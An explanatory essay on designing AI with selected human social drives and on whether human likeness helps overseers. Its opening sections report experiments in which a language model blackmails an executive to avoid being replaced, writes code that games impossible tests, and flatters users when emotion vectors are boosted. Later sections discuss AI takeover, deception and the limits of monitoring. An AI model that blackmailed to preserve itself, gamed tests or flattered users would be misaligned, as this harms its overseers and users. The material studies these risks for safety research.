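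The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. For instance, they respond differently to a user who reports taking a safe dose of a painkiller than to one who reports a dangerous dose. They also affect what the model chooses. The experimenters offered Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities and gave each activity a chess-style rating based on how often the model chose it. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, so an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

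The effects on misconduct were large. In one test, an AI working for a company learns from emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a moderate amount of "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the AI tell the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage over the executive.

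Boosting "desperate" also made the model cheat more often at programming. Some tasks were impossible to complete honestly, so the model could either admit this or write code that passed the tests without doing the job. Across seven such tasks, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the experimenters suppressed "desperate" most strongly and about 70 per cent when they boosted it most. In one case with "desperate" boosted, the model wrote code that checked a few numbers in a list and guessed the total, but its words showed no desperation.

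Flattery was linked to warmth. Boosting the emotions "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and suppressing them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with "loving" boosted it told the user not to fear the gift. Designers who want to copy human kindness without the human wish to please face a similar problem, and adjusting one emotion at a time did not solve it in this experiment.

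These representations probably come mostly from human text. They respond to the feelings of any character, including the user, and they were active in much the same pattern before and after the model was trained as an assistant. That training mainly made the assistant less excitable. It raised "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered "enthusiastic" and "spiteful".

### Telling a motive from an imitation

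A threatening email does the same harm whether the AI that sends it is desperate or is writing the part of a desperate character. But an imitation should end when the role does, while a motive would persist in new situations and might lead the system to get around its developers' attempts to correct it. Researchers can look for the difference by changing the prompt, making the behaviour disadvantageous to the system, or altering the network's internals.

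If a model is only imitating a motive, changing the prompt should easily remove it. Some of the group bias does disappear this way. When Chen put the same task into plain prose, the effect of past rounds vanished in several of the smaller models, though it survived every wording in the nine stronger ones. Stability under a single prompt proves little, because the prompt may create it. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes models that were given a self-contradictory identity in their instructions and kept it when offered a coherent one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still did this to some extent. By this test, Howe and Carroll's models look more like agents with motives, since their trained preferences survived explicit instructions to do the opposite.

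Requiring a model to give something up for a choice helps to separate its behaviour from its statements. Most of the effect of Chen's group labels disappeared when generosity required a sacrifice, which suggests that much of the effect was role-play. A sacrifice can also reveal a preference that is missing from a model's statements. In one of Chen's scenarios, a rival group mistreated the agent's group, and a neutral third group was open to newcomers. The answers from GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra never indicated that they would leave their group, but they always left when they could do so by giving up three of their ten points.

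Losing points is a sacrifice for a model only if it values them, and it may only be playing a character who does. A better test would make the model give up something that training has demonstrably taught it to pursue, such as completing its task.

The steering experiments altered the model's internals and showed that a representation causes behaviour. The same vector increased both blackmail and cheating, which have little in common on the surface. But *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that a concept can influence a model's output just because the model uses it to predict text. Adding the "desperate" vector may just be a way of telling the model to write a desperate character. Showing that the emotion belongs to the system would require a representation that changes with the system's own history and circumstances, and that human descriptions of emotion do not fully explain.

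Sofroniew's group has one example that comes close. During a long programming job, the "desperate" representation became more active when Sonnet 4.5 noted how much of its text allowance it had used with work still to do. This was the model's own situation, but a story about anyone running out of time might well have had the same effect. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that human emotions reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation together, whereas these representations only adjust the output. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the network. The model can keep track of an emotion by drawing on earlier text, so clearing the conversation may also remove the desperation.

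None of these experiments puts a single disposition through all three tests, but flattery would be a good candidate. Researchers could take a model that flatters its users and give it a different role, such as a hostile book reviewer. They could then make flattery cause it to fail at a task it had learned to complete, and finally suppress the "loving" vector. If the flattery came from the role, it would stop at the first step, and if it were a shallow habit of style, it would stop at the second. If it came from a drive for approval, the model might give up compliments at the third step and start leaving bad news out of its reports.

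## Whether the harmful drives can be left out

If such a test found a drive for approval, the AI's makers would want to remove it and keep everything else. Mineault and colleagues hope engineers can be this selective, because a naive copy would reproduce the brain's weaknesses. They don't think copying a better person would solve the problem. Even a copy of Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values, and it might not behave as he did, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. They would select properties such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. They expect selection to be easiest for engineers who copy what the brain computes, or the procedures it uses, rather than its cells. Anyone who simulated a whole brain would have to find the unwanted parts afterwards.

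Robust perception seems safe to copy, since recognising objects reliably would not make an AI greedier. Social abilities can do harm, depending on the motives behind them. Understanding what other people are thinking helps a con man deceive them, and the ability to cooperate helps a gang commit crimes. Engineers who copy these abilities therefore still have to decide which motives to include.

Designers could also leave the motives unchanged and add a mechanism to inhibit harmful behaviour. A white paper from the University of Rochester (2025) proposes an artificial version of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, to inhibit behaviour that breaks established norms. As evidence of the region's importance, the paper notes that damage to it causes compulsive behaviour, confabulation, an inability to plan and a loss of sympathy. But the range of symptoms suggests that the region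 does much more than enforce norms, and nobody has isolated the part that enforces them.

### Taking out spite

Byrnes's more specific plan is to keep modified versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and omit the two hostile ones, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. In the formula reward ≈ F × P × A, the hostile rewards arise only when the friend-or-enemy value F is negative, so a footnote in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests keeping F always positive. Byrnes isn't worried that the AI would then fail to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning should be enough to motivate it.

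That may depend on how low F can go. Suppose ten boys enjoy humiliating an eleventh. Each bully's pleasure is 3, the victim's is −10, and arousal is 1 throughout. The AI regards the victim as a friend (F = 0.5) and likes the bullies as little as its design allows. These invented figures give:

| Lowest F allowed | Reward from the bullies' pleasure | Reward from the victim's pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
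| −0.5 | −15 | −5 | −20 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.2 | +6 | −5 | +1 |

An AI that has to like everyone at least a little would slightly enjoy the scene. Letting F fall to zero solves this, but the AI would then feel nothing if someone later hurt the bullies. A permanently friendly AI would also be easy to exploit. *Social drives 1* points out that people can manipulate anyone who cares about them by acting upset. People who have been fooled often turn against whoever fooled them, but this AI would have to rely on reasoning alone to protect itself.

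Byrnes mainly worries that an AI without spite might misunderstand people. On his account, the brain recognises other people's feelings using predictors trained on the person's own feelings. An AI that had never felt spite might therefore mistake one brother's gloating over another for good cheer. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes thought that an AI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. In his 2026 notes, he still considers this possible, but adds that programmers might be able to leave spite out and work around the problem.

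A single number like F may also be too crude to represent enmity. A reader of *Social drives 1* cited research by Abraham Tesser and colleagues, who found that being outdone at something you care about is more threatening when the winner is close to you. The reader added that people can admire a competitor or feel compassion for an injured opponent. If friends can be rivals, holding F at "friend" would not remove rivalry.

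Byrnes lists three ingredients that programmers would need in order to build such drives into code:

1. The AI needs concepts of human emotions that its reward function can identify. It could have human-like emotions of its own and learn from those, as he thinks people do. Or it could watch a great deal of video, form its own concepts of what people feel, and leave programmers to find and label them.
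2. It has to use those concepts when it thinks about people. Engineers could detect faces and speech with existing software and make it rewarding for the AI to pay attention to them.
3. The resulting thoughts have to produce reward. Video could be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward requires live people who react to the AI. The programmers could choose whom it admires, which parents of teenagers cannot.

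Byrnes leans towards labelling the AI's own concepts, which might also let it recognise spite without feeling it. But nobody yet has a complete model of human emotions to label from. Programmers would also face the visceral reaction updating dilemma, since they would have to either keep updating the labels or freeze them.

### What changes along with a social trait

Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus control friendly and hostile rewards, which would make the two kinds of reward separable. He thinks sympathy and the wish for approval come from the same circuit. People and animals with unusual social motives offer a rough check on both ideas.

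People with psychopathy feel little guilt or concern for others, but they may have a capacity for sympathy that they seldom use. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues showed 18 offenders with psychopathy films of hands hurting or caressing each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other men's, but the gap narrowed when the researchers asked the offenders to empathise. Byrnes theorises that low arousal weakens every reward in the formula, so sympathy and the wish for approval should both be weak. He thinks this explains why sociopaths so readily seek pity, as the psychologist Martha Stout observed, although most people find doing so humiliating.

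In 2014, Stephen Porter and colleagues reported that people with more psychopathic traits took more pleasure in other people's misfortunes. This suggests that sympathy and spite are separable, whereas the same reasoning would predict that spite fades too. An engineer would want the opposite result, though, which is to keep the sympathy and lose the spite. One reader of *Social drives 2* described having almost no guilt or concern for others but a strong need to be liked. If this single account is accurate, sympathy can almost vanish while the wish for approval stays strong.

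Autism provides a more controlled comparison. In 2011 Keise Izuma, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues asked about ten autistic adults and a similar number of other adults to make real donations to charity, sometimes with an observer in the room. The non-autistic participants gave more when watched, but the autistic participants did not. Both groups did better on an attention task when watched, so the observer still affected the autistic participants, but concern for reputation did not make them give more. They also gave money when no one was watching, which is an encouraging sign that generosity can exist without vanity.

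That study was very small, but Eilidh Cage and colleagues found the same result for charity in 2013. They also found that autistic adults gave more to an observer who could later give something back, though the increase was smaller than in other people. An AI with a weak drive for approval might likewise learn to manage its reputation when doing so benefited it.

Williams syndrome, which is caused by the loss of about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7, makes people unusually friendly and unafraid of strangers. In 2010 Andreia Santos and colleagues reported that 20 white children with the syndrome showed no racial stereotyping when they matched good and bad qualities to pictures of people, though they stereotyped by sex as much as other children did. The group concluded that racial stereotypes depend on social fear and gender stereotypes do not. If so, reducing one emotion could remove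 one prejudice and leave another. But the missing genes also cause intellectual disability, heart problems and often severe anxiety about things other than people, and the children's trust in strangers makes them easy to exploit. An engineer could perhaps lower social fear without causing the medical problems, but the gullibility seems to result directly from the lack of fear.

Side effects can also be helpful. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing only the tamest animals. Over generations the foxes became less fearful and aggressive towards humans, and their stress hormones fell. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that tame fox cubs were as good as puppies at following human gestures, although nobody had selected them for this ability. The evidence is less certain for the best-known side effects, such as floppy ears and white patches.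 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the founding animals came from fur farms, where people had already bred foxes for decades, and that some of these traits were older than the experiment. Belyaev's breeders could observe only how foxes behaved around people, but foxes have no reason to fake tameness.

In mice, researchers can change one group of cells at a time. Some of the groups in the hypothalamus that control social behaviour affect more than one behaviour. In 2014 David Anderson's laboratory stimulated cells in the region that triggers attacks. Weak stimulation made male mice investigate and mount other mice, and stronger stimulation made them attack, so removing those cells to prevent violence could also affect courtship. In the same year Catherine Dulac's laboratory activated a different group of cells in males that had never mated. Such males often kill pups, but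 activating these cells made them groom the pups and fight less with other males.

Dulac's laboratory later found cells that were active when mice attacked pups but not during other behaviour. An engineer could hope to leave out cells like these. The mouse results support Byrnes's view that some hostile drives have their own circuits, but they also show that each drive must be tested to find out whether it does. Spite cannot yet be tested this way because nobody has located the human circuit for it.

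### Sympathy without a brake

Removing spite would not make the remaining drives safe. Sympathy Reward motivates whatever makes people feel good, whether or not they want it. Byrnes imagines a powerful AI with this drive alone strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He says sympathy somewhat tempts people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put someone into an Experience Machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences. Approval Reward usually outweighs this temptation, because people want to respect others' wishes and be thought well of.

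The notes present the problem of balancing the two drives as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. If sympathy is strong enough, the AI forces bliss on everyone, and if it is weak enough, it has no effect. The optimist infers that some strength in between must work. The pessimist more or less concedes this but says that nobody knows what that strength is.

Suppose an AI nurse multiplies a patient's pleasure by a weight *w* and compares the result with what it would lose by acting. Answering a call at night takes 2 points of effort and gives the patient 20 units of relief, so the nurse goes only if 20*w* is more than 2, or *w* is above 0.1. Forcing a euphoric drug on the patient would produce 100 units of pleasure, but the nurse would lose 30 points of approval and pride, so it does that only if *w* is above 0.3. Any weight between 0.1 and 0.3 is safe, because the nurse is helpful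 and leaves people's minds alone. With other values, however, the safe range may be empty, so the optimist's argument is weaker than it looks.

Suppose someone invents a drug that produces 400 units. The nurse will force it on patients if *w* is above 0.075, so any weight that makes it answer the call also makes it drug the patient. Byrnes's pessimist fears that an AI might slowly and unintentionally shift society's norms towards accepting forced pleasure. If forcing the first drug on patients then brought the nurse only 10 points of disapproval, the limit would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, which would also eliminate the safe range. The optimist answers that an AI proud of respecting people would notice the drift and resist it. It might, but safety would then depend on the AI's foresight rather than the balance between its drives.

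Approval Reward also feeds status seeking. *Social drives 2* uses it to explain why powerful people surround themselves with flunkies. Praise is pleasant, powerful people can choose their company, and those around them find an important person's approval especially rewarding. An AI that could choose which users to consult might likewise come to favour users who admire it. Weakening Approval Reward would reduce this tendency, but would also weaken its restraint on sympathy. Programmers could not simply delete the approval circuit, because sympathy depends on it too. They would have to control the AI's experience instead, for example by letting it watch people who never respond to it.

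Social drives may also be hard to remove because a mind needs them to develop. David Jilk and colleagues argued in 2017 that drives that promote social interaction may be essential to developing cognitive abilities. A child who finds faces and voices dull will learn less from them. Byrnes thinks children imitate people largely because they want those people's approval, so an AI without that drive might learn less readily by example.

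Language models are evidence against a strict version of this argument, because they learned from text without any innate interest in people. A brain-like AI that learned from experience might still need such an interest. But an interest in people differs from a wish to outrank them, and the argument doesn't show that intelligence requires spite.

### Other selective designs

Some researchers would start from older drives than those Byrnes studies. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. They suggest that an AI could begin with the mammalian part and refine its picture of what people want by watching them. With a more accurate starting point, the AI would need fewer examples and so make fewer mistakes like that of their imaginary household robot, which cooks the family pet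 because it is nutritious.

For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. They don't discuss leaving out rage. If the list only helps the AI guess what people feel, rage should stay, because people do get angry. But they also describe an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", and if the seven systems are to be the AI's own motives, rage is an obvious danger. They also hope that many human conflicts would disappear if an AI could see the values underneath. For example, a friend who wants Indian food for the spice and one who wants Italian for the noodles can both be happy in a Thai restaurant. But this approach wouldn't resolve a conflict between two colleagues who both want to be head of the department.

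Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences builds empathy and little else into its agents. In 2024 work by Feifei Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, a simulated agent learns to associate its own distress with outward signs of it, then responds to the same signs in another agent. The response changes a simulated dopamine signal, so relieving the other agent's distress becomes rewarding. The agent often put rescuing the other agent ahead of its own task. When the experimenters used inhibitory neurons to reduce its empathy, the agent became less altruistic.

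The agent had no rank to gain or enemies to hate, which shows that a program can have something like Sympathy Reward without a hostile counterpart. But its world was very simple, and distress in it had reliable outward signs. The agent could not drug anyone or look away from suffering for long, so the experiment did not test the side effects that worry Byrnes.

Self-other overlap training applies a similar idea to language models. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio (2024) fine-tuned models to make their internal activity more similar when they processed a sentence about themselves and a matching one about someone else. They tested the models with a story in which a burglar asks where to find a valuable object that the model's character wants to keep. One model, Mistral 7B, misled the burglar in 73.6 per cent of answers before the training and 17.2 per cent afterwards.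 For the larger Gemma 2 27B, the rate fell from 100 per cent to 9.3 per cent.

These changes are large, but honesty towards a burglar is an odd measure of success. A model that had partly lost the distinction between its own aims and the burglar's would give the same answer as one that had become more honest. The training also forces the kind of spillover between self and other that, according to *Against empathy-by-default*, ordinary learning soon removes. The spillover might last in a model that stops learning before release, but an AI that kept learning from its own rewards would have an incentive to separate self and other again.

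*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes adding human weaknesses on purpose, by restricting an AI's memory, speed and power to change its own code so that it has roughly human ability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the AI could then keep a copy of Wikipedia. Today's largest language models take up hundreds of gigabytes, so developers passed that limit long ago.

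They also list fourteen biases that might make an AI safer. For example, the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long and difficult a task will be, would make it bad at planning a takeover. Confirmation bias would keep it convinced that helping people is worthwhile, and the bandwagon effect would make it adopt its group's values. The spotlight effect, an exaggerated sense of being watched, would make it behave well in private.

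Most of these biases could just as easily do harm. Someone who underestimates the difficulty of a coup is more likely to attempt one. Confirmation bias protects whatever an AI already believes, including a belief that its makers are incompetent, and the bandwagon effect helps only if the group is good. The spotlight effect is more promising, because it resembles the pride that Byrnes hopes will restrain an AI when nobody is looking. But a capable AI could find out how often anyone checks on it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy urge caution about the biases. They also concede that such a restricted system might not be generally intelligent and that their approach cannot produce a safe superintelligence.

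### Why a loving family is not enough

Giving an AI a good upbringing may seem easier than separating its good drives from its bad ones. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk proposes an AI that resembles the brain throughout and grows up much like a human child, in a caring and supportive environment. He thinks no formula for reward could capture human interests.

But on Byrnes's account, children have a reward function too, and a loving home works partly because of it. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with great affection, and some of those animals later mauled someone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the same point about machines, arguing that a child's tendency to return kindness is part of the child's design and that programmers would have to build it. Jilk's 2017 paper did propose installing social drives before raising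 the AI. One of its co-authors has since given up its optimistic conclusions, explaining in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and that even people who have them behave badly outside the society that keeps them in check.

Upbringing still matters once the drives are in place, as the lasting harm to children raised in Romania's orphanages shows. Several roboticists hope to raise robots to be good. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* recommends adding social abilities in stages and describes a simulation in which what an agent learned from one helpful behaviour carried over to another. But a brain-like AI would go on learning after its upbringing ended. Byrnes compares it to a grown child who moves to a distant city, keeps the habits that suit the new life and drops the others. He thinks the early years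 could matter more if the AI soon took irreversible actions or altered its own code to preserve what it wanted at that point.

Raising an AI through live contact with people would also be slow. Byrnes suggests that an AI might run a thousand times faster than a brain and fit 20 years of experience into a week. If its makers required 5,000 hours of live conversation, that alone would take 30 weeks, day and night. Ten copies talking to ten people at once and pooling what they learned could cut this to three weeks, but a rival that skipped the conversations would still finish first. Byrnes would therefore rely mostly on video, which an AI can watch at high speed, even though video cannot supply Approval Reward.

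He expects similar pressure on the drives themselves, as companies replace generous AIs with ruthless and selfish ones. Suppose ruthless AIs start with 1 per cent of a market, and the ratio of their share to the generous AIs' share grows by 20 per cent each quarter because they drive harder bargains. They will have half the market in a little over six years. If the ratio grows by only 5 per cent each quarter, it will take more than 23 years, which might give customers or regulators time to react.

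An AI selectively designed to lack spite could be easy to make spiteful. If only a minimum value of F keeps spite out, anyone with the source code can lower that minimum. Byrnes notes that most groups working towards brain-like AI are committed to publishing their code.

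## How far human likeness makes an AI legible

An AI is legible to the extent that people can understand and predict its motives. Publishing its code would make it more legible by letting outsiders check which drives its makers had given it. Imitating the human mind might help in three other ways. Overseers could consider what a person would do in the AI's place, examine its internal activity with the methods neuroscientists use on brains, or draw on humanity's long experience of raising and governing people.

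An AI's behaviour can be easy to predict from knowledge of people but hard to read from its code, or the reverse. The code for a whole brain emulation of a surgeon would describe how cells behave without representing ambition explicitly, yet anyone who had worked with the surgeon could guess how the copy would react to a demotion. A household robot might have two lines of code that specify its drives, to keep its battery charged and the floors clean, but knowing people well would be little help in predicting its reactions.

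### Asking what a person would do

Yudkowsky uses genetics to explain why people can predict each other so well by asking how they themselves would react. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. Only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have all ten. A gene that is useless without nine others can spread only once the others are common, so complex machinery has to evolve piece by piece, with each piece becoming nearly universal. People therefore share most of it, and a man can guess how his sister will take an insult by imagining his own reaction. Yudkowsky thinks this habit misleads people when they apply it to AI, because an AI has no ancestry that would give it the same machinery.

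Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, defend anthropomorphic reasoning about brain-like AI, which they call neuromorphic. They argue that if designers copy the brain's essential computations, human behaviour is evidence about how the AI will behave. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarise the practical benefit: people already know a lot about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the AI's training. For example, people often bear a grudge after being embarrassed in front of colleagues, so overseers would know to test for grudges before correcting the AI in public.

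Human likeness could also help overseers infer motives from behaviour. Everitt and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can infer an agent's motives from its actions without assuming something about the mistakes it makes. An assistant that keeps booking expensive hotels may like luxury, or it may be bad at comparing prices. If it makes human mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the first price it sees, an overseer can list the cheap hotels first and see whether the bookings change.

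Jilk's group adds that many human drives fade once satisfied. Someone who has eaten enough stops wanting food, and an AI with drives like that would have less reason to pursue any one goal to an extreme. The argument is less reassuring about the drive for status, since people who have status don't seem to want it any less.

Jilk and his co-authors also argue that it is probably impossible to prove the safety of any AI that acts in the real world, because nobody can foresee every situation it will meet or calculate every consequence of what it does. They are replying to critics who prefer AI with a clean mathematical design in the hope that engineers could prove it safe. If no such proof is possible, brain-like AI is no worse in this respect and has the advantage of resembling something familiar. Everitt and colleagues considered it an open question whether mathematical guarantees would ever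 deserve more trust than a brain emulation. But engineers can predict how many simple machines will behave without proving anything about them, so even if no design can be proved safe, a human-like AI could still be harder to predict than a simpler one.

### The trouble with a partial copy

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-like AI would be more dangerous than either a complete emulation or an AI designed from scratch. Eth (2017) explains the reasoning in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Brain-like AI is messier than a designed system, so it is harder to give it the goals one wants, and it lacks the compassion that a complete copy of a decent person would have. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom compares the approach to copying a classmate's exam answers, which can earn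 a pass without any understanding. Everitt and colleagues attribute similar doubts to Yudkowsky, and the wiki entry *Neuromorphic AI*, by Alex_Altair and plex, reports the same ranking.

Eth draws the relationship between safety and likeness as a J-shaped curve. These invented scores show how it arises:

| Likeness to a human brain | Ease of choosing its goals | Human values it brings along | Total |
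|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Nearly complete | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Complete | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Eth therefore favours emulation. Bostrom was less sure, partly because designed AI would probably follow emulation, and people would then face a second dangerous transition.

The curve is based on the assumption that an AI gains human values only when the copy is almost finished. If sympathy has its own circuit, as Byrnes believes, engineers could copy that circuit early and give some human values to an AI that was otherwise quite unlike a person. One missing part could also make another part dangerous. The AI nurse with sympathy but no wish for approval would be worse than a nurse with neither, because it would force drugs on its patients. Safety would then depend on which parts the engineers had copied, so overall likeness to a person would be a poor guide to it.

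Compassion might also be among the last traits that an emulation reproduces accurately. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that reproducing human values may take a more faithful copy than producing an agent that can do paid work. A company selling emulated accountants would soon notice if they couldn't add up, but it might never notice that they cared less about other people than the originals had. Bostrom expects crude emulation to come before accurate emulation and to produce "a distorted human-ish mind". Such a mind could be more dangerous than an alien one to people who predict its behaviour by analogy with humans, because it would seem normal on most days and its co-workers would expect it to act normally even when the missing part mattered.

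### An easy safety argument and a hard one

Byrnes distinguishes two ways of arguing that an AI with human social instincts would behave well. The easy argument is that the AI lies within the human range in every respect, so everything we have observed in people applies to it. The hard argument needs a theory of how innate drives and life experience combine to produce moral feelings. With such a theory, engineers could predict how an AI unlike any person would turn out, and choose a design they liked. Nobody has this theory yet, and Byrnes leaves a gap in his argument where a textbook explaining it would go.

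Byrnes thinks only the hard argument will be available. An AI probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community. Its makers probably won't have copied all of the human social circuits, and Byrnes suggests that a realistic hope might be to understand the 20 per cent of the circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social behaviour. The AI could also have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. Byrnes doesn't know whether extra intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious link between the two in people, since the mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and good, while the physicist William Shockley was brilliant but, in Byrnes's view, not good.

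"Every respect" is a demanding condition. If 20 characteristics matter and the AI has an independent 95 per cent chance of being within the human range on each, its chance of being within the range on all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Even then, it could combine them in a way no human ever has, for example by being very patient and very ambitious after growing up entirely among software.

A faithful emulation comes closest to meeting the condition, because it starts as a copy of a person. But it leaves the human range as soon as its owners run it at a thousand times normal speed or make a hundred copies that work together. In reply to the claim that emulations would be well understood, *Superintelligence 27* lists the objection that people know much less about how a modified emulation would behave.

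Even ordinary people can be hard to predict in an unfamiliar situation. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, without telling them the shocks were fake. Psychiatrists had predicted that about one person in a thousand would continue to the highest voltage. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 did. Some volunteers may have guessed that the shocks weren't real, but the psychiatrists still failed to predict how people much like themselves would behave.

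Even if an AI's motivations fell within the human range, that would not show much about whether it could be trusted, because the range includes embezzlers and tyrants. Overseers would also have to show that the AI resembled decent people, and that decent people would stay decent in its circumstances.

Seth Herd, a co-author of the 2017 paper, gave up its optimistic conclusions for related reasons. In 2025 he wrote in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that he had only "semi-endorsed" them, as a compromise with his colleagues. He doubts that engineers can reproduce human social instincts, or that the instincts would work outside human society, and he notes that people often behave badly even within it. He traces genocide and slavery partly to psychopaths, but also to normal people who persuade themselves that the victims started it, or who go along because refusing would endanger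 their families.

Herd still accepts much of the paper's reasoning, but he now values the comparison with humans mostly as a warning. People already know that humans can be deceitful and determined, and that capable humans can do more damage. Someone who pictures AI as human-like, but without human kindness, may see the danger sooner. Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026) largely agrees with the writer Roon that picturing "guys living in computers" is better preparation for the future than avoiding all human comparisons, although the post dismisses the idea that AIs might be sentient.

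The analogy with humans is safer as a reason to check an AI for flaws than as a reason to assume it has none. Human treasurers sometimes steal, so an overseer has reason to audit an AI treasurer, and if the comparison is wrong, she has only wasted some time. If she skips the audit because her human treasurer would never steal, she is relying on a scruple that the engineers may not have copied into the AI.

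### Reading the code

In a brain-like AI, the reward function could be short enough for a person to read, even if the trained network was enormous. An inspector could confirm that it contained no Approval Reward, or notice that a new version had lowered the minimum value of F and so made spite possible again. A language model's code can't be checked this way, because its makers never write its motives down.

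But the code shows only innate drives, and most wants are learned. Suppose two identical household robots get 10 points for a clean floor. Each can ask the children to pick up their toys or lock the toys in a cupboard, which always works but loses 3 points for the effort. In the first home the children obey nine times in ten, so asking is worth 9 points on average and locking 7, and the robot learns to ask. In the second they obey twice in ten, so asking is worth only 2 points, and the robot learns to lock the toys away. An inspector comparing the code would find no difference between the robots, so to predict their behaviour she would also need to know what had happened to each.

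Names in a program can mislead too. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then believed it understood something. He advised them to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. CLARION's "Dominance and Power" variable deserves the same test. Setting it to zero removes whatever it does in the program, which may be only part of what makes people want power.

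### Looking inside

While the code shows what an AI started with, its internal activity could show what it wants now. In a symbolic architecture such as CLARION, the drives are labelled, so an overseer could print the strength of each one at every decision. If an agent cancelled a colleague's project just as its drive for dominance peaked, she would know what to investigate. Learned desires in a neural network have no labels, so she would have to find them the way neuroscientists do, by recording activity, silencing some units and stimulating others.

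This should be easier in software than in a brain. Baldi and Segerie point out in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety* that researchers can run far better controlled experiments on artificial networks than on brains. They can record every unit and replay the same moment repeatedly, changing one thing each time. The experiments that made a language model blackmail more by boosting its internal representation of "desperate" relied on this kind of access. But the advantage comes from being software, so an AI that resembled no living thing would have it too.

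Human likeness might help overseers locate an AI's motives. If an AI had a counterpart to the hypothalamic cells that make mice attack, its overseers would know where to look for aggression. But this would help only with motives whose circuits neuroscientists have mapped, and they have not yet mapped the human circuits for spite and admiration.

Methods borrowed from neuroscience can also produce convincing mistakes. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor running Donkey Kong and two other video games. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found some that only one game needed. Those transistors performed simple operations that the other games happened not to depend on, but a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might have concluded that the cells were specialised for Donkey Kong.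 An overseer who found units that an AI needed only when it seized control could easily make the same mistake, and removing those units might leave the AI's desire for control intact.

### Borrowing from human institutions

Baldi and Segerie observe that human intelligence has never been safe. It has produced wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction, and they think humanity has survived because it has many layers of protection. Most people are born with some empathy. Parents correct them, religions and schools teach them a few simple rules, and neighbours watch them. Laws, police and prisons back up these informal protections. Each layer has a rough counterpart in AI, from training on human feedback to off switches. Overseers can use the comparison to look for gaps, since any method that works on people but that nobody has tried on AI, such as rehabilitation, may be worth adapting.

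Several imperfect safeguards can be very effective together. If each of four safeguards stops nine harmful plans in ten, and they fail independently, only one plan in 10,000 gets past them all. But if one plan in a hundred is deceptive enough to defeat every safeguard, at least one in a hundred will get through. Human institutions face this problem with gifted criminals, and it would be worse with an AI that was better at deception than the people and programs guarding it.

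Some layers also depend on facts about human bodies. Prison works because a burglar is in one place at a time, but locking up one copy of an AI doesn't stop the others. Baldi and Segerie acknowledge that AIs can copy themselves exactly and share what they learn. They also note that it takes about two decades to produce a well-behaved adult but about one year to produce a leading AI model, which leaves far less time to notice problems. Most of these institutions also depend on nobody being much more powerful than everyone else.

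Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that overseers should expect no better conduct from a generally intelligent AI than from well-behaved people and trained animals. By his definition, an AI has "bounded alignment" if nearly everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable nearly all the time. He thinks a stricter standard is impossible to meet, even in principle. For example, a robot attendant in a nursing home would need initiative, imagination and the ability to keep learning, and with those abilities it could also deceive and disobey.

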